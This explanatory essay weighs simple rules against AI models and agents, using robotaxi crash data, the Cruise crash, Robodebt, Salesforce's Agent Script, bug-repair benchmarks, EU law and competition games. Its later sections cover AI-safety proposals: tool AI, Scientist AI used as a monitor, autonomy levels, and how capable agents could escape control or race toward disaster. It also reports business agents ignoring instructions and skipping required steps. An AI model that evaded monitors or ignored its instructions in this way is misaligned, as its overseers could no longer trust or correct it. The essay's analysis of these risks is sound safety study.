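Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in federal reports over nearly 2 million miles to the end of September, including one that sent someone to hospital. Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, published in October, covers about 3.1 million miles to 18 October with no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news brief. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. A narrower definition of injury, or of when the software was driving,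 might explain the disagreement.

The newsletter's crash count doesn't support its title. Twenty-four crashes in 2 million miles is 12 per million, but companies report bumps that people don't. IIHS judged that only 22% of the automated-driving crashes in its sample were serious enough to report to the police. At that share, Tesla would have had about five such crashes, or 2.6 per million miles, compared with a national rate of 3.3 for human drivers. Tesla's true share may well be higher, because NHTSA dropped some of the most minor incidents from its reporting rules in 2025. On this evidence, Tesla's cars could be somewhat better or considerably worse than human drivers.

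Tesla's favourable figures need the same care. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that in July Elluswamy cited more than 380,000 driverless miles without a "notable" incident. Motorhead's count includes three driverless crashes in May and three in June, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable. Tesla's *Article 39* reports that its supervised system drove 793,000 test miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by the software. But a person was watching the road and ready to intervene, so this result reflects the software and the driver together.

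An earlier comparison shows how easily crash rates can mislead when crashes are counted differently for humans and fleets. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, mostly with monitors on board, and put this at eight times the human rate of one crash per 500,000 miles. That human rate is close to the national number of crashes divided by miles driven, which counts a collision between two cars once. A fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes. Counting each human-driven car that crashes gives one per 300,000 miles, which lowers the ratio from eight to about five. The ratio would be lower still if the 14 included bumps that people would not report.

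Tesla's robotaxis have driven too few miles to be judged on serious injuries, the most important measure. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, 3.1 million miles would produce about 0.65 serious-injury crashes, so Tesla could have none and still be no safer than the average driver. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, puts Tesla's best week at 558,000 miles. At that pace, the fleet would need another five months to reach about 14 million miles, the distance at which a record with no serious crashes would be good evidence of an improvement.

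### Whether the validation layer makes the difference

Even a perfect comparison of the two fleets could not isolate the effect of Waymo's validation layer, because Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, has driven without a person on board for far longer, and operates on different streets.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale on which it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Waymo has not published those tests, and it competes with the companies it is warning about. As Axios points out, the standards Waymo recommends would favour the company with the longest head start. Thirumalai may be right, but regulators should ask for the test results before basing rules on his claim.

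Waymo could settle much of this by running the same scenes in its simulator with the layer on and off and counting the collisions in each. It could also publish how often the layer rejects a path on real roads, along with a simulation of what the car would have done otherwise. If most rejected paths would have been harmless, the layer may be causing needless braking. If it almost never rejects a path, most of the safety comes from elsewhere.

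### The Cruise crash

The October 2023 crash involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows how a sensible fallback can cause an injury. Most of the facts come from the recall report Cruise filed with NHTSA that November and the January 2024 report it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

On the evening of 2 October in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software could then either keep the car where it was or pull over to clear the lane. The car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

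Pulling over is the right response to a minor collision, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The software pulled over because it had classified the collision as an impact on the car's side, when the woman was under the car. It had not tracked her position accurately. A side camera captured her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or follow them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

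This failure was only partly due to the hand-written rule, which relied on bad information from perception software. But pulling over after a side impact is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the rule let the car move even though the software hadn't established that.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that the cars would stay put after such a crash. This better fallback was even simpler than the one it replaced. Staying put can also be wrong, for example on a level crossing, but after a collision with a person it has the advantage that it depends on fewer facts.

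Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would have occurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles. Most fleets with this fault would have driven that far without discovering it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule simple enough to apply with a pocket calculator. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used the rule to find people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

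A person's entitlement to the payments depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only what employers reported, which was often a total for the year. If a person did not supply fortnightly figures, the scheme divided the total evenly over the period and used the average to calculate what they should have received.

An invented benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone is out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly receives A$550 each time, then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. The rule averages the total of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would have been A$100, so the person is wrongly billed for an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total.

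Officials had used averages before, but mostly to decide which cases to look at, and staff could ask employers for payslips. Robodebt largely removed that step and left recipients to prove their income, sometimes from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. A government lawyer had advised in 2014 that raising debts this way was inconsistent with social security law.

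In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it estimated that the government had raised about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

The averaging rule had most of a script's advantages. It was cheap and repeatable, and anyone could have checked the arithmetic. Those advantages helped the government make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. A learned model would not have been the obvious remedy, because the fortnightly figures existed on payslips and the scheme needed to obtain them or leave the person alone.

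### Warning signs and how to measure them

The refund shop can look for four signs that a rule is not doing its job. Any of them is a reason to test alternatives on the same cases, but not to assume that a model would do better. Driving needed a more capable mechanism, but Robodebt needed better facts and Cruise's fallback needed to do less.

#### The rule rests on a proxy

A proxy is a quantity used in place of the one that matters, as average income was for fortnightly income. Suppose the shop's policy allows 30 days from delivery, but its script counts from the order date because that is the date in the database. The two dates usually give the same answer, but they differ for customers whose parcels were late, who already have a reason to complain.

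The shop can measure the share of decisions that change when it uses the true quantity. To do this, it can collect delivery dates for a few hundred past requests and run the script on both dates.

The sample has to come from the decisions that do harm, such as refusals, because the overall error rate can be low even when most of those decisions are wrong. Suppose that of 1,000 welfare recipients, 900 have steady incomes and 100 have irregular ones. A rule that averages income sends demands for money to 18 people in the first group, who all owe it, and to 60 in the second, who don't. The rule is right about 940 of the 1,000 people, or 94%, but 60 of its 78 demands, or 77%, are wrong.

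#### The inputs vary more than the rule allows

Programmers can add a rule for every situation they have seen and still meet new ones, as early developers of self-driving cars did. The shop can estimate how often this will happen with a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed. It sorts its past cases into kinds, counts the kinds that occurred exactly once, and divides that count by the total number of cases. The result is the estimated chance that the next case will be of a new kind.

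If 2,000 requests include 60 kinds that each appeared once, about 3% of future requests will be of a kind the shop hasn't seen. At 10,000 requests a month, that is 300. The shop should repeat the estimate as it collects more cases. If the share falls quickly, a few more rules may be enough. If it barely falls, rules will never cover every request, and the shop needs clerks or a model for the rest.

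The estimate depends on how finely the shop divides cases into kinds, and it assumes that next month will resemble the last. New cases are dangerous only if the script decides them anyway, so the shop should check that the script hands off any case it doesn't recognise.

#### Nobody can contest the output

Objections are the easiest way to discover that a rule is wrong, but only if people can make them and someone acts on the result. From 2017 an Australian tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that income averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at his level. The Robodebt scheme continued for more than two years.

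A low rate of appeals is therefore weak evidence that a rule works. Some people don't know they can appeal, some no longer have the paperwork, and others pay because they are afraid. The shop should review a random sample of decisions that nobody disputed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 refused customers complain and the shop finds it was wrong about 60, so it might put its error rate at 0.6%. If a review of 300 of the other refusals finds 45 more mistakes, the real rate is about 15%, and roughly 1,500 customers gave up money they were owed.

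It is also worth recording how long a correction takes, and whether the shop then changes the rule or only the one decision.

#### The fallback assumes facts that nobody has checked

Every fallback relies on an assumption. Cruise's pull-over was safe only if nobody was under the car. The shop may have a fallback that resends a refund if the bank doesn't confirm it within ten seconds, which is safe only if the first refund failed. If the refund went through and only the confirmation was lost, the customer is refunded twice.

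Tesla's fallback sometimes depends on whether a remote operator can see enough to drive. Motorhead found five crash reports in which an operator was driving the robotaxi remotely, three of them since January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, notes that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. Takeovers that end well don't produce crash reports, so the useful figure would be collisions per takeover.

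To test a fallback, the shop can list the facts it depends on, make each one false in turn in a test system, and count how often the fallback still acts. For the payment script, the shop can let payments succeed, block the confirmations, and count the double refunds. A car developer can place a dummy at different positions around and under the vehicle. Waiting for the situation to occur in normal use is not enough because the fault may be too rare. By the same arithmetic as for scripts with clean runs, 5 million miles without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one in 1.7 million miles, and Cruise's fault was at least six times rarer than that.

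## What competition does to deployers that restrict their systems

The cost comparison for the refund shop left out its competitors. If a rival's agent settles every request in seconds, some of the 30% of customers who wait for the shop's clerks may buy from the rival next time.

Losing a small share of customers to the wait can cancel the saving from using staff instead of an agent. If each error costs the shop $200, the script with staff costs $13,400 a month and the script with an agent costs $26,000, so using staff saves $12,600. If each customer who leaves because of the wait costs the shop $50 in future profit, that saving disappears when about 250 of the 3,000 customers who wait each month leave, or one in twelve.

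A business may also be able to launch an agent sooner. The software company Salesforce claims in *The "Intern" in the Machine* that releasing an agent early and adjusting it in use is 6 to 10 times faster than traditional coding, but it gives no data. The method also exposes real customers to the agent's early mistakes.

But a simple mechanism usually costs less to run, as Azure found, is easier to audit, and can't make up a policy. In 2024 the chatbot on Air Canada's website had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada had to pay only about C$800, though, which would worry a large company only if many customers claimed.

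### Salesforce's return to scripted steps

Salesforce sells customer-record software, and companies can use its Agentforce platform to build agents that draw on those records. In December 2025 Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive there, said "we all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago", according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Parulekar blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Agents also lost track of their task when users asked distracting questions. The Decoder, summarising a report by The Information, described a move towards simple, rule-based automation. A spokesperson denied that Salesforce was backtracking.

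Keenan, in *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, reports that the home security company Vivint found that its agent was not sending satisfaction surveys despite clear instructions. Other customers found that models began to skip steps when given more than eight instructions.

Salesforce's remedy was Agent Script, a constrained language in which a developer sets what the model may choose for each decision. Salesforce's *Agent Script* illustrates the language with a returns agent. The agent's three main actions are to verify the customer, find the order and authorise the return. A condition on an action can hide it from the model until earlier steps have set the right variables. For instance, the model cannot authorise a return until the order lookup has marked an order as eligible. Ordinary software enforces the condition, and a developer can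 test the condition without calling the model.

Salesforce wrote this agent in three versions. In the strictest, the model only copies the customer's input into variables and words the replies. In the loosest, it also chooses among the available steps and fills in the order number. Unless the returns software checks again, the model might authorise a return for a different order by the same customer than the one the lookup marked as eligible. The strictest version fixes the order number once the lookup has succeeded. In all three versions, the identity check takes only an email address, which a stranger might know. The language can guarantee that a check runs before a return goes through, but the developer still has to make sure the check is adequate.

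#### Retreat or refinement

Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, rejected the idea that the company had lost faith in language models. Morgan reports in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that Thattai said customers were moving from trials to real work, and that in finance or healthcare "90% consistency is not okay". The recruitment company Adecco, for example, uses agents to assess job candidates. The model handles the conversation, but the underlying process has to be the same every time. Keenan makes the same case more forcefully, arguing that business systems always needed such controls and that journalists mistook a new layer of control for a loss of confidence.

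The dates support Thattai. Salesforce unveiled Agent Script at its Dreamforce conference in October 2025, before Parulekar's remarks, and Futurum Group's *Dreamforce Highlights Agentic Enterprise Messaging and Strategy for Salesforce* describes it as a response to problems that were already holding back adoption. The two accounts agree on what went wrong. The earlier Agentforce left every decision to the model, and Salesforce tells software architects that an agent could pass its tests and then behave differently in use. Even a simple exchange needed at least three rounds of model calls. Salesforce now advises architects to write a decision as code whenever they can, which matters more to a deployer than whether the change counts as a retreat.

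#### What Salesforce did in 2026

Agent Script became generally available in February 2026. In April, Salesforce published the language and its development tools as open source but kept the software that runs the agents proprietary.

Salesforce's engineers reached a similar design for an internal job, according to FORSMILE's *SalesforceのインフラAIエージェント* (2026). They wanted agents to reduce the processor capacity that thousands of internal services had reserved but mostly weren't using. A longer prompt did not make the agents reliable, and neither did splitting the work among several agents, because the same inputs produced a different plan on each run. The engineers then gave the calculation to a standard optimisation program, which gives the same answer every time. Agents still investigate the scattered configuration files and prepare the changes. The engineers reported much better reliability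 but gave no figures for it or for money saved.

Salesforce also loosened some restrictions. Its customer service agent had recommended competitors' software, so the company told it never to mention another company's product. The agent then could not help customers connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce replaced the ban with a general instruction to act in the customer's interest while remembering that it worked for Salesforce. The company compares today's agents to interns, who start with a script and earn more freedom.

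In September 2026, Salesforce offered both constrained and more autonomous agents. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*, describes seven ready-made agents. Salesforce promotes one, for back-office work, by emphasizing its fixed execution and its record of every action. Another, a sales agent called Hunter, plans its own tasks and pursues a goal over weeks. Rijo notes that the announcement did not explain how customers would limit what Hunter may do without approval.

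Agentforce kept growing. In December 2025 it was on course for over $500 million in annual sales. By the quarter that ended in July 2026, the annual figure had passed $1.5 billion, according to *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026). In December 2026 Salesforce stopped publishing that figure and instead reported that its AI had completed 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, up from a recalculated 4 billion in the previous one. The task count is hard to interpret because it covers AI features as well as agents (EconoTimes, *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3*, 2026) and doesn't measure what customers paid.

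Salesforce's shares fell more than 10% for a different reason, a weak sales forecast, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. In the same quarter Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, which automates customer service, and agreed to buy a similar company, Cresta, for $2.7 billion.

Scripted steps evidently didn't stop customers from buying agents, and they may have helped sales. But no published figures separate sales of tightly scripted agents from sales of freer ones, so we can't tell from the growth which kind customers prefer.

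Sales of agents can also rise while many projects fail. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner forecast that businesses would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. It also forecast that a third of business software would include agents by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. Even if these cancellations happen, they would not show that simpler mechanisms were replacing agents, because a company that cancels one agent may replace it with a script, a clerk or a better agent.

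### How long a simple design lasted in software repair

The comparison is cleaner in software repair, because researchers have run fixed workflows and agents on the same bugs for more than two years. The usual test is SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. A system reads a report and edits the code, then hidden tests check whether the bug is fixed and everything else still works.

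In 2024 Xia and colleagues built Agentless, a three-phase workflow for fixing bugs. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) lists the phases as localisation, repair and patch validation. The model first narrows the project down to the lines likely to be faulty, then writes many candidate fixes, and the workflow tests them to pick one. Agentless solved 32% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite at about $0.70 each. That was more than any open-source agent had solved at the time.

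Its advantage did not last. The table shows the share of bugs each system fixed in two studies from November 2026. SWE-agent has special tools for editing code, and mini-SWE-agent is a stripped-down version that can only run terminal commands.

| Benchmark | Model | Agentless | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Qwen3.5 27B | 31.7% | 23.0% | 40.3% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.0% | 53.3% | 56.0% |
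| SIExBench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 26.1% | 34.8% |
| SIExBench | Qwen3.5-Plus | 9.9% | 28.6% | 33.5% |
| SIExBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.0% | 31.7% | 34.8% |

The SWE-bench Lite results come from *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026). Agentless still beat SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 27B, the weaker of the two models, and did so again in two repeat runs. With that model, 223 of SWE-agent's 300 runs ended only when the budget ran out. A fixed workflow like Agentless avoids this because it always reaches its last step. But with Claude Haiku 4.5, both agents solved nearly twice as many bugs as Agentless.

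The comparison is slightly unfair to Agentless, because the researchers had to run it without one of its methods for finding relevant files. Agentless had also scored about 41% with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though that is still well below 56%.

In *SIExBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on 161 bugs that expose private information, for example by writing a password to a log. They used versions of Agentless and SWE-agent adapted to handle Java as well as Python. The adaptation may have weakened Agentless, but Agentless also came last on the bugs in Python, the language its designers built it for.

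#### Why the workflow lost its cost advantage

By early 2026 the difference in price was already small. *SGAgent* (2026) reports costs of $1.30 per bug for Agentless and $1.48 for a multi-agent system. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Agentless cost more per solved bug than any of the five agents, whichever model they used. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it cost 33 cents per solved bug, compared with about 2 cents for mini-SWE-agent.

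Part of the reason is that the workflow does the same work on every bug. Zhang and colleagues set it to consider 10 groups of possible locations and write 10 fixes for each, while mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.6 Luna stopped after an average of 10 steps. The workflow also has trouble recovering from an early mistake. If it picks the wrong file in its first phase, all its fixes change the wrong code, whereas an agent can run a test, see the failure and look elsewhere.

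Agentless was therefore a good choice for the models of 2024, which were poor at deciding what to do next, because it didn't require them to. Later models got better at those decisions. A deployer who restricts a mechanism because the model is unreliable should repeat the comparison whenever a new generation of models comes out. A restriction that exists for another reason, such as a cap on refunds, doesn't become outdated when models improve.

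The repair results should not be applied directly to refunds. An agent that repairs software proposes a change, which a programmer can test before anyone uses it. Zhang and colleagues also ran every system in an isolated container with no network access except to the model, so the agents had little authority despite having a great deal of autonomy. Their output still needed checking, since 62% of the failed attempts across all the systems produced a valid change that left the private information exposed. A refund agent pays out real money, and there is no hidden test to show whether a payment was right.

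### What European law rewards

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, exclude systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Act therefore does not cover the shop's handwritten refund script, but it does cover the shop's message sorter, which is a trained model, and any workflow or agent that uses a language model.

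The word "solely" makes it less certain that some scripts fall outside the Act. Azure's software extracts rules from an agent's past runs, and a person only reviews those rules. The finished script infers nothing when it runs, which suggests that it is outside the Act, but a regulator could argue that its rules were not defined solely by people.

The Act places a light burden on most businesses. Its heavy duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but not those that handle shop refunds. Even in those fields, Article 6 exempts a system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Examples in the recitals include sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicate applications. A company that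 supplies such a system must record why it thinks the exemption applies and register the system.

An employer could probably use the exemption for a model that sorts job applicants' emails by subject. An agent that assesses the applicants, as Adecco's do, would be much harder to exempt, because Article 6 always counts a system in these fields as high-risk if it profiles people. A deployer may avoid the high-risk duties by removing the model or giving it a very small task, but the Act has no exemption for controls like those in Agent Script, such as writing the order of the interview in code. Fixed steps do make the duties on records and oversight easier to meet.

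Amendments in 2026 weakened this incentive for now, because an employer that gives up an agent today avoids duties that its competitors won't face for another year. The amendments postponed the high-risk duties for fields such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as lifts to 2 August 2028. They kept the definition of AI and the exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

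The Act also defines its scope by how a system works, not by how much harm it does. It would not cover a harmful rule like Robodebt's, which people wrote and a computer executed. EU data protection law fills part of this gap by restricting fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, whether or not AI makes them. New EU product liability rules, for products sold from 9 December 2026, also treat all software alike. They cover injury, property damage and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as a wrongly refused refund.

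### A game between two firms

A simple game with invented payoffs shows when liability would change what competitors do. Two firms each decide whether to restrict their systems. If both restrict, each earns 10. If only one restricts, it earns 6 and the other earns 12, because customers move to the faster service. If neither restricts, no customers move and both pay for more mistakes, so each earns 7.

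The table shows one firm's payoff for each choice, with different levels of expected liability for not restricting.

| Firm's choice | Rival restricts | Rival does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 10 | 6 |
| Don't restrict, no liability | 12 | 7 |
| Don't restrict, expected liability of 1.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Don't restrict, expected liability of 3 | 9 | 4 |

Without liability, a firm earns more by not restricting its system, whatever its rival does (12 instead of 10 if the rival restricts, 7 instead of 6 if it doesn't). So neither firm restricts and each earns 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had restricted. An expected liability of 3 for firms that don't restrict reduces their earnings to 9 if the rival restricts and 4 if it doesn't. Restricting then earns more in both cases, so both firms restrict and each earns 10.

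A liability of 3 is more than it takes to make both firms restrict. Restricting is each firm's better choice, whatever its rival does, once the expected liability exceeds 2, the extra profit from being the only unrestricted firm. If it is between 1 and 2, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one sells a restricted service and the other an unrestricted one.

Expected liability is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount. A 30% chance of paying 10 and a 1% chance of paying 300 both give an expected liability of 3, but the second does so only if the firm has 300. For a small firm that would go bankrupt after paying 50, the 1% chance gives an expected liability of 0.5, so not restricting its system is still the dominant strategy. Lawmakers can address this by requiring insurance, because an insurer that can pay 300 will charge the firm for the risk in advance.

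Even without liability, restricting dominates if customers would pay a firm more than 2 extra for a restricted service that they can audit. Salesforce is counting on such customers when it promotes its back-office agent's records. This demand is most plausible where the buyer suffers from the mistakes, but a shop's customers rarely ask how it processes refunds before they buy something.

The result depends on the assumption that both firms do worse when neither restricts. That fits a market where agents mainly take customers from rivals and mistakes are expensive. It fits software repair less well, because agents solved more bugs there at a lower cost. If both firms earned 11 without restrictions, and nobody else was harmed, restricting would be the worse choice and liability would have no problem to solve.

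Firms that compete repeatedly may also restrict without being forced to. Suppose each restricts for as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other stops. A firm that stops first gains 2 in the first period (12 instead of 10) and loses 3 in every later one (7 instead of 10). If it values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses are worth 3*d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least the 2 it gained when *d* is 0.4 or more. Most established firms are more patient than that. But each firm has to notice when the other has stopped restricting, and a shop can't see whether its rival's payment software still has a cap.

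## Limiting capability as a safety strategy for AI developers

A shop that handles refunds with a model can restrict how it uses the model, but the companies that train models decide what kind of system to build. Since 2012, researchers have proposed that these companies leave certain capabilities out of their most advanced systems. The researchers worry mainly about a very capable agent that pursues goals its developers never intended and that nobody can stop.

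### What developers could leave out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early proposal in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI (reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*). He wanted advanced AI to work like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but lets the driver decide whether to take it. A "tool AI" calculates which action would best achieve some aim and explains the result to a person, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, and a person who reads both can reject the first.

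Tool AI gives up speed and independent action but not intelligence. It may therefore plan far better than the person who reads its plans, which makes that person's review a weaker check. Stuart Armstrong, who studied question-answering AI, noted that a summary might leave out the drawback people would care about most.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption that very advanced AI would be a single mind with goals. Drexler pictured a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a book, with limited time and resources. Together the services could do almost anything people want done, including the research that produces new services. They could also be used to build agents, but progress wouldn't depend on agents. This approach means giving up open-ended assignments, such as telling one system to make money however it can. Somebody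 also has to decide which services to connect and what the combination may do.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. They argue that a system needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world to escape human control. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and limits the system's actions to answering questions.

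One part of the design generates possible explanations of the data and gives more weight to those that are short and fit well. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits of hidden instructions would cut that weight about a thousandfold. The other part estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is true. It starts afresh with each question, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next. It could still suggest the experiment most likely to settle a scientific dispute, but people would have to run the experiment and enter the results. The proposal was a research plan, and its strongest guarantees hold only as computing power grows without limit, so a real system would only approximate the right probabilities.

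Bengio and colleagues also want to use a Scientist AI as a monitor that blocks an agent's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. They say this monitor must be at least as capable as the agent. NASA, by contrast, advises that a monitor on an aircraft should be simpler than the system it watches. A simple monitor works for braking because it can decide from distance and speed alone, but no short formula covers every action a general agent could take. Scientist AI therefore has little autonomy or authority, but it is not a simple mechanism, and engineers would find it much harder to verify than a braking check.

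The narrowest proposal comes from researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems in five levels. At the lowest level, a model's output affects nothing else in the program. They oppose only the highest level, where a system writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints". At the lower levels, developers control all the code an agent can use and can, for instance, block it from messaging outsiders.

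Most coding agents now write and run their own code, so whether they reach the top level of the scale depends on whether a sandbox counts as a predefined constraint. The scale also leaves out authority. The shop's assistant that draws charts with Python in a sealed sandbox might be at the top level, while an agent limited to fixed tools would be a level lower but could do much more damage if one of those tools can issue unlimited refunds. Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy makes agents more helpful and efficient. This is hard to reconcile with their claim to find no clear benefit in full autonomy, unless they mean that the final level adds little.

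### Whether agents would displace tools

The writer Gwern gives the main argument against tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The argument is partly economic. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. The person may eventually make the results worse too. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, human players once improved the programs' choices, but by about 2007 human mistakes, even misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

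Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses what to look at learns faster. Suppose a model has to find the price above which refund requests become suspicious, to within a thousandth of the price range. It would need roughly a thousand randomly chosen examples. If it can choose each price to check, it can halve the remaining range each time and finish in about ten checks. Finally, an agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

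That last step assumes that the agent has learned when to stop acting, as Gwern acknowledges, and developers who prefer tools doubt that it will. The argument about learning is also weaker than it seems, because many of the choices Gwern lists, such as which examples to train on, happen inside the computer. The Go program AlphaGo became superhuman by playing against itself, and a company could use a program trained that way only to recommend moves. A developer can therefore train a system with agent-like methods and sell it as a tool. This doesn't help Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues think training by reward is one of the ways a system acquires dangerous goals.

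The economic argument is stronger, and the market has mostly supported it so far. Agents now fix more software bugs than predefined workflows do, often at a lower cost, and businesses keep buying them. Gwern expected regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the shift to agents without removing the pressure for it. Tools can remain in use where delays do little harm or mistakes are serious, as with the shop's expensive refunds.

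### Whether general methods make restrictions obsolete

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a related conclusion from the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a task into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually did better. This pattern occurred in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

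On this view, a company that builds hundreds of narrow, carefully bounded services will lose to one that trains a single large model on everything. This is a serious problem for Drexler's account, because developers now usually train one general model and adapt it to many tasks. Waymo's abandoned modules and the bug-fixing workflow Agentless also fit this pattern.

But Sutton's lesson is about how to make a system good at a task, so it doesn't apply to safety limits such as the shop's refund cap. Scientist AI also relies on general learning, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to become more accurate with more computing power. Sutton's examples are also all tasks that a program can try millions of times and get a clear score, and nobody can learn to avoid a real-world catastrophe that way.

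### Whether a restricted system stays restricted

A short program can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the best next action, carrying out that action and feeding back the result. Karnofsky treated the separation between calculating and acting as a safety feature of ordinary software, but it also lets anyone replace the acting step with such a program. Bengio and colleagues say Scientist AI could also be turned into an agent, by accident or on purpose. They also warn that several narrow agents might work together in ways their developers didn't intend.

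To keep users from building an agent out of a question-answering model, the Scientist AI proposal has another copy of the model check each question and answer. It also calls for security measures and laws, on the view that technical measures alone won't be enough. The checks are most practical when the developer keeps the model on its own computers and can spot a long series of questions that looks like an agent at work. Once people can download the model, they can delete the checks. Restricting a system to answering questions can therefore protect against an agent that emerges unintentionally, but it offers much less protection against a user who wants one.

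A narrow interface has a similar weakness. The four-label limit protects the shop even if its message sorter is a general model, but the model can still write programs or plan an attack. The developer's staff use the model without that limit, and a thief who copied it from the developer would get all its abilities. In line with this, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company.

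Developers can remove abilities from the model itself by training it on limited data, or by training a small model to copy a large one on a single subject. Bengio and colleagues suggest both. The small model is safer even if someone steals it, but the second method leaves a large model that somebody still has to guard.

### Why racing teams cut precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) how competition could keep developers from showing restraint even if they all understood the danger. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*.

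A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, and every team gets 0 if a disaster happens. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. At *e* = 0 the team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team has a capability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.5, and that enmity is 1. If the leader chose precautions of 0.4, the runner-up could win by cutting its own to just under 0.1. It would do so because it prefers an almost 10% chance of winning safely to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its precautions to 0.3, so that the runner-up can't win even with none. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

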